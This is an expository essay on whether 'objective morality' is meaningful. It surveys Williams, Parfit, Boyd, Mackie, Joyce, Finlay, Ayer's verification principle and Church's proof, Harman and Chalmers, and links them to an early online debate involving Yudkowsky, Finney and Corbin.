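Derek Parfit treated as primitive the concept of a reason for acting that a person can have regardless of what he wants. Bernard Williams doubted that this idea was intelligible. His *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) uses the example of Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family wants him to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen has no wish to join and hates everything about military life. His father may still insist that there is a reason for him to join.

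Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts, and that nothing can do that unless it connects with what moves the person. Owen therefore has a reason to join the army only if he could reason his way to joining from something he already cares about. Williams allowed for mistakes about the facts. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol, even if he believes it contains gin. If no sound reasoning would lead Owen from his present motives to joining, then his father's claim that he has a reason to join is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

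Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. People can call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal. Williams asked what they would add by saying that he has a reason to be nicer, if nothing he cares about would lead him to treat her better. Corbin had made much the same demand when he asked Yudkowsky to say "X is wrong" in other words.

Parfit answered that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it would move anyone. He imagined a man who will die young unless he takes a medicine. The man knows this, thinks it over carefully, and still has no wish to take it. If Williams is right, the man has no reason to take it. Parfit thought the man obviously has a reason, which is the many years of happy life he would otherwise lose.

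Parfit admitted that "counts in favour of" is only another way of saying "is a reason for". He thought people could grasp the concept of a reason by thinking thoughts that contain it, such as that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony. "Possible" is also hard to define without going in a circle, yet few people conclude that nobody understands it. Parfit came to suspect that he and Williams had never really disagreed, because Williams lacked the concept Parfit was using.

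Williams could equally have suspected that Parfit only thought he had it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example "It is five o'clock on the Sun" shows how this can happen. Everyone knows what five o'clock and the Sun are, so the sentence sounds informative. But the time of day at a place on Earth depends on where the Sun is in the sky there, and nobody has said what the time on the Sun would depend on. "A reason for Owen that has nothing to do with what he wants" also consists of familiar words and may have the same fault.

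People can feel that they understand a concept whether or not they have it, so it is more useful to look at what they can do with it. A colour-blind woman can't tell red socks from green ones, but she can find out that other people can. If she numbers the socks and asks two friends in separate rooms to pick the red ones, both will pick the same numbers. Williams could try something similar with Parfit's supporters. They would all say that people have a reason to avoid agony, but so would nearly everyone who hates agony, with or without Parfit's concept. The informative cases are those where people's concerns differ, such as whether you have a reason to give up your own happiness for strangers, and believers in Parfit's reasons disagree about those. Their disagreement doesn't prove that they have no concept, since people who understand "the best explanation" also disagree about which explanation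 is best. But Williams would not find the kind of evidence that the colour-blind woman finds.

### "Good" as a name, like "water"

Realists who think goodness is part of the natural world don't need this special insight. They borrow an account of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed for names and words like "water". In 1700 nobody could have defined water as H₂O, but the word still referred to H₂O because that was the stuff people drank, washed in and called "water". Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ, even if they believe the same things about it as people on Earth believe about H₂O.

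Richard Boyd extended this account to morality in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He held, roughly, that a word refers to a kind of thing if dealing with that kind tends, over time, to make what people say about it with the word more accurate. He suggested that "good" refers in this way to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with whatever makes them support one another. People learn from experience how different arrangements affect these needs, and gradually adjust what they call good. For example, people in a society that approves of child marriage may see what the practice does to girls and change their minds.

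If Boyd is right, people can talk about objective morality before anyone can define it. On his account, one of Finney's infinitely many rankings is special because it fits the property that has been guiding people's use of moral words. Moore's question can also stay open, just as "Is water really H₂O?" was a good question in 1700 although the answer was already yes. Boyd's account also gives naturalists a reply to Bush, who complained that they only relabel facts about wellbeing. They can say that identifying goodness with such facts could be a discovery, as identifying water with H₂O was.

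In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged the comparison by inventing another planet, Moral Twin Earth. Suppose the property that guides people's use of "right" on Earth turns out to be having the best overall results. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to decide what to do, and they praise and blame one another much as we do. But they are somewhat more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are, and the property that guides their use of "right" is conforming to certain duties, such as the duty to keep promises.

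Suppose a dying man gives a friend his savings, and she promises to build him a marble tomb. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the money would pay for a clinic in a village that has none. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to build the clinic, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. On Boyd's account, the visitor has said that building the clinic would have the best results, and the Twin Earthling has said that it would violate a duty. Both statements can be true, so the speakers have not contradicted each other.

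This verdict would be correct for water. If the visitor points at a lake of XYZ and says "that isn't water", and a local says that it is, they will stop arguing once a chemist explains the difference. But they could learn everything about the properties behind their two uses of "right" and still argue about what the friend should do with the money. Horgan and Timmons concluded that both speakers mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right. If so, the properties guiding the two uses can't give the word its meaning.

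Boyd's defenders can reply that the speakers' plans conflict, not their beliefs, since one favours a clinic and the other a tomb. That is plausible, but it makes the moral facts less important than realists want them to be. The Twin Earthling can accept every fact about what Earth calls "right" and still see no reason to change her plan. Boyd's defenders can also reply that with enough experience the same property would come to influence both planets, but nobody knows whether that is true even of the societies on Earth.

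Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, doubts the comparison with water for simpler reasons. You can't point to a sample of goodness and say "that stuff there, whatever it is", and it would be absurd to look for its molecular structure. Speakers also have no agreed experts on goodness to rely on, whereas people who can't tell an elm from a beech can rely on botanists.

### Objectivity as a moral claim

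Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought it was a mistake to look outside morality for something to support it. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996), he mocked the idea that moral claims need special moral particles, which he called "morons", to make them true. The "exotic knot of energy" that Yudkowsky described to Elis would have been another example of the kind of thing Dworkin thought morality didn't need.

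Some people say that abortion is wrong, then add that it is objectively wrong and would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Dworkin thought that the addition was still a claim about abortion, because it denies that anyone's opinion affects whether abortion is wrong. Philosophers often take it instead as a claim about what the universe contains. On Dworkin's view, people have to defend it with moral reasons, for example that the wrong lies in what happens to the fetus. He also argued that sceptics take a moral position themselves, because saying that nothing is really wrong implies that nobody has a duty to refrain from anything.

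This gives "objective" a definite content for anyone who already understands "wrong". But an astrologer could try a similar defence, saying that anyone who denies that Saturn affects people's careers is taking a position in astrology and so should consult the charts. Dworkin's defenders can answer that astrologers make predictions about careers, which anyone can check without a chart, whereas moral judgments don't predict anything. That protects morality from refutation by science, but it won't reassure someone with Finney's doubts, because he suspected that claims of this kind, which nothing outside morality could count against, are empty.

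Blackburn, a British philosopher, reached a similar account of "objective" from the opposite starting point, the emotivists' idea that moral sentences express attitudes. He tried to show that people who have only attitudes are still entitled to talk as realists do, a project he called quasi-realism. Like other theories of its kind, quasi-realism has to explain what moral words mean inside "if" clauses, but its account of objectivity doesn't depend on the details. In Blackburn's view, someone who says that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it is expressing opposition both to kicking dogs and to letting people's enjoyment decide the question. The speaker objects because of the dog's pain, which would be the same whatever people felt about it.

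Yudkowsky's 2002 account fits this pattern, since his decisions against murder do not change when he imagines feeling differently about it. Corbin's view that a person's disapproval can apply to all times and places also fits. On Blackburn's terms, Corbin could have called murder objectively wrong without changing any of his other beliefs.

Blackburn, a quasi-realist, was willing to say that cruelty is wrong, that this is true, and that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because he thought that calling a moral claim true only repeats the claim. This makes it hard to find a sentence that a realist accepts and he rejects. James Dreier (2004) named this problem "creeping minimalism" and suggested that philosophers instead compare how the two sides explain moral belief. To explain what it is to believe that there is a cup on the table, you have to mention cups at some point. Similarly, a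 realist will mention wrongness in explaining what it is to believe that cruelty is wrong, whereas a quasi-realist will mention only people, their attitudes and the causes of those attitudes.

The two sides may also differ about error. Blackburn explained "I may be wrong about this" as the thought that some improvement in my outlook, such as more information or more sympathy, might change my mind. Andy Egan (2007) argued that if nothing I would count as an improvement could change one of my moral views, then by Blackburn's explanation I can't be mistaken about it, although I can still think that other people are mistaken about theirs. Blackburn disputed this. Realists don't have this difficulty, because they can allow that anyone's firmest convictions may be false. Yudkowsky was worried about this kind of error in 1998, when he wrote that human morality might be wrong.

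### Mackie's error theory

Mackie argued against Hare that a world with objective values would differ from one without them, but he thought the actual world has none. To argue for this, he had to say what objective values would be. In a passage Finlay quotes, Mackie wrote that people who call an act wrong mean that it calls for a response in a way that is "absolute, not contingent upon any desire or preference or policy or choice". He argued that nothing has this feature, based on disagreement and on what he called "queerness".

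Mackie's argument from disagreement is more careful than the one Yudkowsky refuted with Galileo. Mackie accepted that people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as scientists do when they draw different conclusions from inadequate evidence. He thought moral disagreements have a different cause. For example, people mostly approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they approve of it. If people's ways of life explain their moral views, there is no need to suppose that they perceive objective values, some less accurately than others. Realists can reply that societies apply the same general principles to different circumstances. Mackie answered that people usually condemn an act because it immediately strikes them as wrong, and seldom because they have derived its wrongness from a principle.

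Mackie's argument from queerness begins with how strange objective values would have to be. Whether you act on the fact that a train leaves at noon depends on whether you want to travel. An objective value would be a fact with a demand for action built into it, whatever you wanted. People would need a special faculty to detect such facts, since sight and hearing don't reveal demands. Mackie also asked how an act's wrongness is connected with its other features. People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, and he wanted to know what in the world this "because" could stand for.

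Mackie saw that a realist's best reply was to point to other things we accept that are just as strange, such as numbers or necessity. Cuneo's comparison of moral facts with facts about justified belief is a reply of this kind. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) argues against this whole strategy.

Error theorists need moral claims to have a definite content, because you can't judge that something is too strange to exist unless you know what it would be like. For Mackie, the content is that people have reasons to act regardless of what they want, an idea Williams found unintelligible. An error theorist therefore has to agree with Parfit about what moral claims mean, even though she thinks none of them are true. She can compare such reasons to a round square. People know what a reason is from everyday cases, as when thirst gives you a reason to drink, and they know what it is for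 something not to depend on desires, so they can see that nothing is both a reason and independent of desires. A follower of Williams will instead compare such reasons to five o'clock on the Sun. The time of day depends on the Sun's position in the sky, so "five o'clock" has no meaning on the Sun itself. If reasons depend on desires in the same way, "reason" has no meaning once desires are taken away.

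Richard Joyce, a leading error theorist since Mackie, has not always distinguished these two verdicts. Finlay's *Errors upon Errors* (2010) quotes his response, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), to the philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that it makes no sense to ask whether an action is wrong, period. Joyce replied, "Quite so; it makes no sense", and added that people nevertheless speak of actions this way. Taken literally, this reply is the claim that such talk is empty. Finlay also notes that Joyce seems to define error theory as the view that basic moral statements are "untrue", which covers both false statements and those with no truth value.

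### Finlay's objection and Joyce's reply

Joyce's main argument is that morality requires demands that apply to people regardless of their desires and are more than the rules of some institution, and that nobody can defend the existence of such demands. The second condition is needed because many ordinary rules also apply regardless of people's desires. You may not move a rook diagonally in chess, however much you want to, but if you don't care about chess, you can ignore its rules without being irrational. Joyce thinks that people who make moral claims assume a greater authority than this. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Myth of Morality* explains that he regards this assumption as non-negotiable, meaning that nobody would recognise a claim as a moral one without it.

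Stephen Finlay agrees that no demand has such authority but denies that moral claims imply that any does. He thinks acts are wrong relative to some end or standard, much as things move relative to something else. He imagines an ancient mariner who watches two ships, one at anchor and the other adrift, and says that the first has stayed still and the second has moved. If asked, the mariner might add that he means absolute motion, which doesn't exist. His statement about the ships is still true because he based it on their positions relative to their surroundings. Likewise, a person who says murder is wrong may have a false theory about the authority of morality and still be right about murder.

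Joyce agrees that talk of motion survives such mistakes but thinks moral talk is more like talk of witches. To decide between the two comparisons, Finlay considers when people would stop applying the word. Nobody would go on calling a woman a witch after deciding that she had no supernatural powers. But if people decided that Fred West, an English serial killer, had no genuine reason to refrain from his crimes, Finlay thinks they could still call the crimes wrong, because they can make sense of a rational villain. They can also ask whether it is rational to do what they morally ought to do. If he is right, people don't treat the authority that Joyce describes as part of what "wrong" means.

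In his reply, which Finlay reports and answers, Joyce imagined a judge at the Nuremberg trials who begins his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". People would say the judge had said far too little, and would want him to drop the phrase. Joyce took this as a sign that Finlay had misplaced the condemnation by directing attention to the judge's feelings instead of the deeds.

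Finlay answered that the judge's claim relates the deeds to an end, such as general human wellbeing, without describing it as "our" end. What the Nazis did was terrible for human wellbeing whatever anyone's standards were, so the judge can truthfully say that it was wrong irrespective of standards. Finlay used ordinary conversation to explain why adding "according to our standards" sounds so weak. A rugby captain doesn't begin each instruction with "if you want us to score", because everyone on the team shares that end. A speaker who leaves the end unstated when the listeners may not share it is demanding that they do, and the judge withdraws this demand by adding the phrase.

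This reply resembles Yudkowsky's defence of his calculation and has the same problem as Boyd's account. The accused at Nuremberg could truthfully have said that their acts served their own ends. Finlay regards this kind of confrontation as a breakdown of moral discussion, and thinks it is rarer than philosophers suppose. People who argue about abortion, for example, usually look for a premise the other side accepts. But he grants that someone who condemns the perpetrators of atrocities to their faces may well assume that morality has more authority than it does. So his objection protects many moral claims from error theory, but perhaps not the ones people most want to call objective.

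Bloomfield, in *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, also thinks that error theorists build too much into morality. He accuses them of arguing that morality requires magic and then correctly pointing out that there is no magic. Joyce widened his case in a later book. According to *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (Jaquet 2025), the book uses three independent arguments, based on naturalism, the unreliability of moral intuitions, and moral responsibility. Jaquet finds all three unpersuasive, and objects that the argument from naturalism assumes that the world contains only physical facts.

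### A public exchange and a survey

The dispute about authority came up again in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate on whether morality is objective. The philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that some things are good and worth desiring, just as some things are true and worth believing. Peter Wildeford asked what standard made them good. He said that the rules of chess don't prove that there is One True Game. He accepted that there are facts about which actions best satisfy a given system of values, and he was willing to call these objective moral facts. But he thought that all reasons depend on some condition, such as "if you want to avoid unnecessary suffering", and that some of these conditions are so deep in human psychology that people don't notice them.

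Chappell replied with a puzzle about prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and people examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so past experience fits both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Chappell asked whether there is a fact about which prediction is more reasonable, or whether that too depends on a person's ends. If there is such a fact, it seems as mysterious as a fact about what is worth wanting. He added that dismissing everything of this kind would mean treating many sensible philosophical questions as nonsense, which he could not believe. Wildeford could accept that green is the better prediction and still deny that this settles what anyone should want.

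A philosopher with Wildeford's views could reasonably call himself a realist or an anti-realist, which makes surveys of the profession hard to interpret. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62 per cent of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The question was "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" Respondents had to decide for themselves what the terms meant, so quasi-realists, for example, had to decide whether talking like a realist was enough to count as one.

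Of the respondents, 1,024 answered a more detailed question that let them choose more than one view. Their answers give some idea of what they had in mind.

| View | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |
| Other | 17.9% |

Constructivists hold that people, or rational agents, in some sense make moral truths by their choices or reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a form of realism. Expressivism includes emotivism and Blackburn's quasi-realism. The table suggests that the realists divide fairly evenly between naturalists and non-naturalists, so the 62 per cent probably combines two large groups with incompatible accounts of what a moral fact is. Respondents who shared Finney's suspicion could reply that the question was too unclear to answer.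 The summary figures count this reply under "other", with replies such as "no fact of the matter" and "undecided", so they don't show how many people gave it.

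## What a test of meaning may demand

Anyone who calls a question too unclear to answer is applying some standard of clarity. Finney and Corbin each had one in mind when they asked about objective morality, but neither spelled it out. On 3 December 2002, Corbin admitted that he agreed with the logical positivists. The next day he wrote that the absolutists had a mistaken idea of how people come to know things. He added that the positivists would have said the same, writing "arghh" before their name and "(shudder)" after it.

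The claim that "objective morality" is meaningless depends on a test of meaning that is worth accepting and that the phrase fails. The positivists proposed the best-known test, but they had great trouble stating it in a way that excluded nonsense without also excluding much of science.

### Ayer's principle of verification

Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) brought the positivism of the Vienna Circle to English readers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Ayer held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false because of what its words mean, as in logic, or if experience could support or undermine it. He thought that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress" met neither condition, and so was nonsense. The experience only has to be possible in principle. Nobody in 1936 could visit the far side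 of the Moon, but "there are mountains on the far side of the Moon" had a meaning because people knew what they would look for there.

Under the principle as EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer* quotes it, a sentence has factual meaning for a given person only if that person knows how to verify it. Finney could therefore have said that "objective morality" had no factual meaning for him without saying whether it had any for Yudkowsky.

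Some positivists had held that a statement is meaningful only if observations could prove it conclusively. The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, explains why this fails. No number of poisonings proves that arsenic always poisons people, so scientific laws would be meaningless. If the test is instead whether observations could refute a statement, the laws pass but "there is at least one red swan" fails, since there may always be a red one that nobody has found. Accepting either proof or refutation still excludes "every question has an answer", "most ravens are black" and claims about electrons. Ayer wanted all of these to count as meaningful, so he proposed a weaker test. Under it, a statement has factual meaning if you can combine it with other premises and deduce an observation that you couldn't deduce from those premises alone.

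Ayer thought moral statements failed even this test. He considered two ways of making them testable. One defined "right" as "generally approved of" or "approved of by me", and the other defined it as "likely to produce the most happiness". He rejected both because a person can say without self-contradiction that something most people approve of is wrong, or that it would be wrong to do what produces the most happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* traces Ayer's chief argument for emotivism largely to Moore, and this step resembles Moore's open question argument. The same objection counts against Corbin's translation of "morally wrong", which combined general disapproval with the speaker's own.

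That left what Ayer called the "absolutist" view, on which people know moral truths by intuition. He objected that intuitions conflict and that no observation can decide between them. A moralist who says he knows he is right is describing his state of mind, and his opponent can say the same. Moral statements are therefore unverifiable on the absolutist's own account, so by Ayer's principle they have no factual meaning. He concluded that moral concepts are "pseudo-concepts". Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than if he had said "You stole that money" in a tone of horror.

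This argument needs the verification principle, because without it, conflicting intuitions suggest only that people cannot find out who is right. Ayer's conclusion was also broader than Finney's doubt. Finney could not see what would single out one morality as the objective one, whereas Ayer denied that "wrong" has any factual content.

Some definitions of "objective morality" satisfy the principle. Yudkowsky's definition by the choices of superintelligences does, because people could in principle build the machines and watch what they choose. The principle threatens only definitions under which no possible observation would count for or against a moral claim. Yudkowsky seemed to hold such a definition in December 1998, when he admitted that no experiment could test the value of a choice.

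### Church's proof

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin showed that any sentence passes the test as worded in 1936. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes if we add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red". Together they imply "this is red", which doesn't follow from the added premise alone.

Ayer's second edition, in 1946, therefore restricted the added premises by distinguishing two kinds of verifiability:

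- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails another observation statement that they don't entail by themselves.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't entail by themselves. Each premise must be true by virtue of meaning, directly verifiable, or already known on independent grounds to be indirectly verifiable.

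Under these rules nobody could use Berlin's premise without first establishing that it was itself verifiable. But the American logician Alonzo Church (1949), reviewing the new edition in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, produced a premise that met the rules and still let everything in. He needed only three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let O1 be "the kettle is whistling", O2 "the cat is on the stairs" and O3 "the lamp is lit". Let S be "murder is objectively wrong". Church's premise is then:

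P = (not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

In words, either the kettle isn't whistling and the cat is on the stairs, or the lamp is lit and murder is not objectively wrong. The proof has three steps:

1. Add O1 to P. If the kettle is whistling, the first half of P is false, so the second half must be true and the lamp is lit. You couldn't have deduced that from the kettle alone. P is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
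2. Add S to P. If murder is objectively wrong, the second half of P is false, so the first half must be true and the cat is on the stairs. Unless P entails this by itself, S has made the difference, and S is indirectly verifiable.
3. Suppose that P does entail O2 by itself. Then each half of P must entail it, including "O3 and not-S". O3 alone doesn't entail O2, so not-S has made the difference, and not-S is directly verifiable.

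So either "murder is objectively wrong" or its denial passes Ayer's revised test. The denial of an empty statement is also empty, so if the denial has content, the statement must too. But "there is a blick under the mat" and the sentence about the lazy Absolute pass by the same argument. Church had found that the test excludes nothing, so neither realists nor sceptics can use it to settle whether the phrase has meaning.

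Carl Hempel, himself a positivist, had a simpler objection that assumes more. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes the test for meaning because it entails "this is red". Suppose that every sentence that passes is either true or false, and that the thing is red. If the whole sentence is true, the Absolute is lazy, and if it is false, the Absolute is not lazy. Either way, "the Absolute is lazy" has a truth value, even though it was supposed to be meaningless. A positivist could refuse to call the whole sentence true or false, but then a sentence could pass the test and still lack a truth value.

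Another objection is that every version of the principle seems to fail its own test. It doesn't look like a truth of logic, and it is hard to say which observation would bear on it. If it describes how people use the word "meaning", the evidence is against it, since people think they understand many claims that nobody could check. Ayer answered in 1946 that he intended the principle as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. That removes the contradiction, but nobody has to accept a definition. A realist can agree that "murder is objectively wrong" lacks factual meaning in Ayer's sense and ask why that matters.

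W. V. O. Quine objected in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that we test sentences against observation in groups. When astronomers found that Uranus was not following its predicted path, they could have blamed Newton's law of gravitation. They supposed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The observations of Uranus had counted against a set of assumptions, and astronomers had to choose which one to give up. Ayer had already accepted in 1936 that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

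If observations test whole groups of sentences together, a moral sentence can belong to one of the groups. From "murder is objectively wrong", "people who do what is objectively wrong usually feel guilty later" and "Smith has committed murder", you can predict that Smith will probably feel guilty. If he doesn't, that counts against the group. A positivist will object that the moral sentence adds nothing to the prediction, because "murderers usually feel guilty later" gives the same result more directly. That objection is reasonable, but making it a rule would require a general way to tell which sentences add something, and Ayer's revision had failed to provide one. He still believed that evidence and meaning were closely connected, and thought that a reliable criterion would have to wait for a better account of how evidence supports a claim.

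### Harman's burning cat

Gilbert Harman raised the question of idle sentences in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), without a general theory of meaning. In his example, you come round a corner and see some youths pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. You don't need to work out that this is wrong, because you seem to see it. Harman compared this with a physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We need to mention the proton that caused the trail to explain why she made this observation. To explain why you thought the burning was wrong, we need to mention the cat, the fire and your moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need a further fact that burning cats is wrong, since you would apparently have had the same thought without it.

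Nicholas Sturgeon disputed this last claim in *Moral Explanations* (1985). An act's wrongness depends on its other features, so to imagine that the burning was not wrong, you have to change something else about it. You might imagine that the "cat" was a stuffed toy, but if you had seen that it was a toy, you wouldn't have thought the burning wrong. Harman had imagined removing the wrongness while leaving all the cruelty in place, which assumes that cruelty is not enough to make an act wrong. Sturgeon's opponents may object that he relies on moral assumptions, but the physicist also relies on assumptions, because she needs a theory of particles to treat a vapour trail as evidence of one.

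Sturgeon also pointed out that people often use moral facts as explanations. They say Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved, and they think he wouldn't have done it if he hadn't been.

This doesn't settle whether wrongness explains anything. When a man walks along a sunny wall, his shadow moves with him, and it would have stayed still only if he had, but the shadow doesn't cause him to move. Your thought about the cat might likewise depend on the act's wrongness even though only the cruelty has any effect. Sturgeon's side can reply that wrongness consists in features such as cruelty and so has their effects, just as a traffic jam can make you late even though it consists of individual cars. Naturalists can give this reply, but realists who think that moral facts have no effects on the world of experience can't.

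Harman's argument is about evidence. Even if he was right, it would show only that people's moral observations give them no reason to believe in moral facts, not that nobody understands what such facts would be. His central question, whether you would have had the same thought if the act had not been wrong, makes sense only if "wrong" does. Finney would have had to say that he couldn't follow that question, but Mackie could use the argument to support his view that moral claims are false.

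### Emotivism and the word "if"

Ayer thought moral sentences stated no facts but expressed the speaker's approval or disapproval and prompted people to act, with varying force. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is partly a command, "you ought to tell the truth" is a gentler one, and "it is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion. Ayer said in 1946 that he would keep this account even if his positivism failed, so Church's proof doesn't refute it.

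Emotivism gives the sceptic an alternative to calling moral talk nonsense. Finney and Corbin could both have accepted that "murder is wrong" serves a purpose, while denying that it describes anything. But emotivism has drawbacks. Ayer had to say that two people who differ over whether thrift is a virtue are not contradicting each other. He thought that people who argue about morality are really arguing about facts, such as what somebody intended or what an action will lead to. If they agree about all the facts and still differ over the verdict, he wrote, they can only resort to abuse.

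A harder problem takes its name from two philosophers, Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with this inference:

1. If John killed Jane, he did something wrong.
2. John killed Jane.
3. So John did something wrong.

The conclusion clearly follows. For the emotivist, "did something wrong" in the conclusion expresses the speaker's disapproval of what John did. The words can't do that in the first premise, because John's own lawyer could accept that premise while believing that John never touched Jane. If the words change meaning between lines 1 and 3, the inference should fail, as it does when someone argues that banks lend money, that the river has two banks, and that the river therefore lends money. Since the inference about John succeeds, the words presumably mean the same in both places, and that meaning can't simply be the expression of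 disapproval.

Blackburn suggested in the 1980s that the first premise expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it disapproves of believing that John killed Jane without also disapproving of what he did. If she accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of. Critics replied that she is contradicting herself, and that Blackburn's account shows only that she fails to live up to her own standards. Expressivists have proposed many repairs since then, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

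The Frege–Geach problem is a serious difficulty for Ayer's simple theory, but it doesn't show that moral sentences state facts. "If there is a blick under the mat, the floor is damp" and "there is a blick under the mat" together entail that the floor is damp, although nobody knows what a blick is. A word's use in valid arguments of this form shows only that it has the grammar of a descriptive word. So a sceptic who gives up emotivism because of the problem could go back to saying that the phrase "objective morality" is empty.

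In 1984, Ayer was tempted to think that Mackie's error theory was closer to the truth than his earlier view, perhaps because of the ways moral claims resemble ordinary assertions. Error theory can be true only if moral claims have content.

### Bridgman's operations

Ayer later acknowledged that he had not made clear whether the verification principle was only a way to separate sense from nonsense or a claim that the method of verifying a sentence gives its meaning. The American physicist Percy Bridgman had already proposed something like the second version for scientific terms. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations. On this view, to know what "length" means is to know how to measure it, such as by laying a rod end to end along an object.

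Bridgman was impressed by Einstein's analysis of "simultaneous". Physicists had assumed, without examining the assumption, that they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein asked how anyone would find out, and concluded that observers moving relative to each other would get different answers, none of which was the correct one. Finney had the same kind of suspicion about "objective morality", and a definition like Bridgman's would have answered him. Yudkowsky's proposal to define the phrase by what superintelligences choose is a rough attempt at such a definition.

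But scientists did not follow Bridgman strictly. Nobody can lay a rod between here and a star, so astronomers measure that distance by other operations. Bridgman accepted that in principle they had a different concept, which ought to have a different name. On his view, a procedure could not give the wrong distance. In 1952 the astronomer Walter Baade announced that his colleagues had misjudged a class of pulsating stars used to estimate distances, and the accepted distance to the Andromeda galaxy roughly doubled. If "the distance to Andromeda" had meant the result of the old procedure, the old figure would have been right by definition. Astronomers said it had been wrong, because they thought several procedures could measure the same distance, some better than others.

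Ayer similarly argued that blood on Jack's jacket may be evidence that Jack is the murderer but is not part of what "Jack is the murderer" means. He also came to agree with Hempel that scientists can't define their quantitative concepts by what they can actually observe.

Requiring a single procedure that defines "objective morality" is therefore too strict, since "distance" would fail that requirement as well. A fairer one is that people should have several ways of approaching the thing, which can correct one another. Morality has something like this. People abandon a principle when it implies something horrible in a particular case, and they change their minds about a case when they see that a principle they trust covers it. But these corrections start from what a person already believes. Astronomers who began with different estimates could check them against the same stars, while Street's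 Caligula could make his principles and his verdicts fit each other perfectly and still favour torture. "Objective morality" doesn't fail the milder requirement outright, but it lacks a check that doesn't depend on the convictions of whoever carries it out.

### Barring the disputed word

Corbin's test was whether someone could say "X is wrong" in different words. The philosopher David Chalmers has developed a more forgiving version. *Verbal Disputes* begins with William James's story of people arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the opposite side. They disagreed over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and James told them that the answer depended on which of two things they meant by "going round". The question of whether a tree makes a sound when it falls where nobody can hear it is similar.

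To find out whether a dispute is only about a word, Chalmers bars the word and asks whether the parties can still state a disagreement that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that settling it either way would settle the original. People arguing about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he cut his former wife's throat. But if they are arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else except the word. The parties need to restate only part of what is at issue, not translate the whole sentence, so words that nobody can define exactly can still pass the test.

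If Yudkowsky and an opponent had tried this in 1999, barring the words "objective", "moral", "right" and "should", they could still have disagreed about whether superintelligences with separate origins would make the same choices. That disagreement would have been real, but settling it would not have settled the original one, since superintelligences could agree without a moral truth or disagree despite one. The method would work better for two people who both define morality by God's approval, as Craig did, because they could drop the phrase and argue about God instead. Chalmers stresses that a dispute may be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another, so we cannot use the method to judge a phrase apart from the people using it.

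He applies the method to a follower of Kant and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. They can agree about which acts fit Kant's principles and which have the best results. If they bar the word "right", they will say that they disagree about what people ought to do. If they also bar "ought" and every other moral word, they will have no way to state their disagreement.

This was the sign of a verbal dispute in the case of "planet", but Chalmers thinks the moral dispute is different, and that the two philosophers just have no other words for their disagreement. He imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". Its speakers couldn't restate a dispute about whether somebody is tall, but the dispute might still be real. He calls a concept "bedrock" if people can have substantive disputes about it that they can't clarify in more basic terms. His candidates include consciousness,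 existence, and certain kinds of "ought", though he puts a question mark after the last. He says in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that he regards more philosophical disputes as substantive than the positivist Rudolf Carnap did.

Calling a concept "bedrock" could become an excuse for never explaining anything, so Chalmers allows it only rarely. Two people who agree about everything else in a description of a vehicle, for example, can't plausibly claim a deep disagreement about whether it is a car. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way of recognising a bedrock concept, but he offers some clues. One is an argument like Moore's, that a question stays open whatever definition anyone proposes. Another is that the concept keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts while resisting analysis itself. "Ought", unlike "blick", does well on this second clue. A dispute about whether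 a belief is justified can turn into one about what people ought to believe, and a dispute about whether a killing was murder can turn into one about whether the killer ought to have done it.

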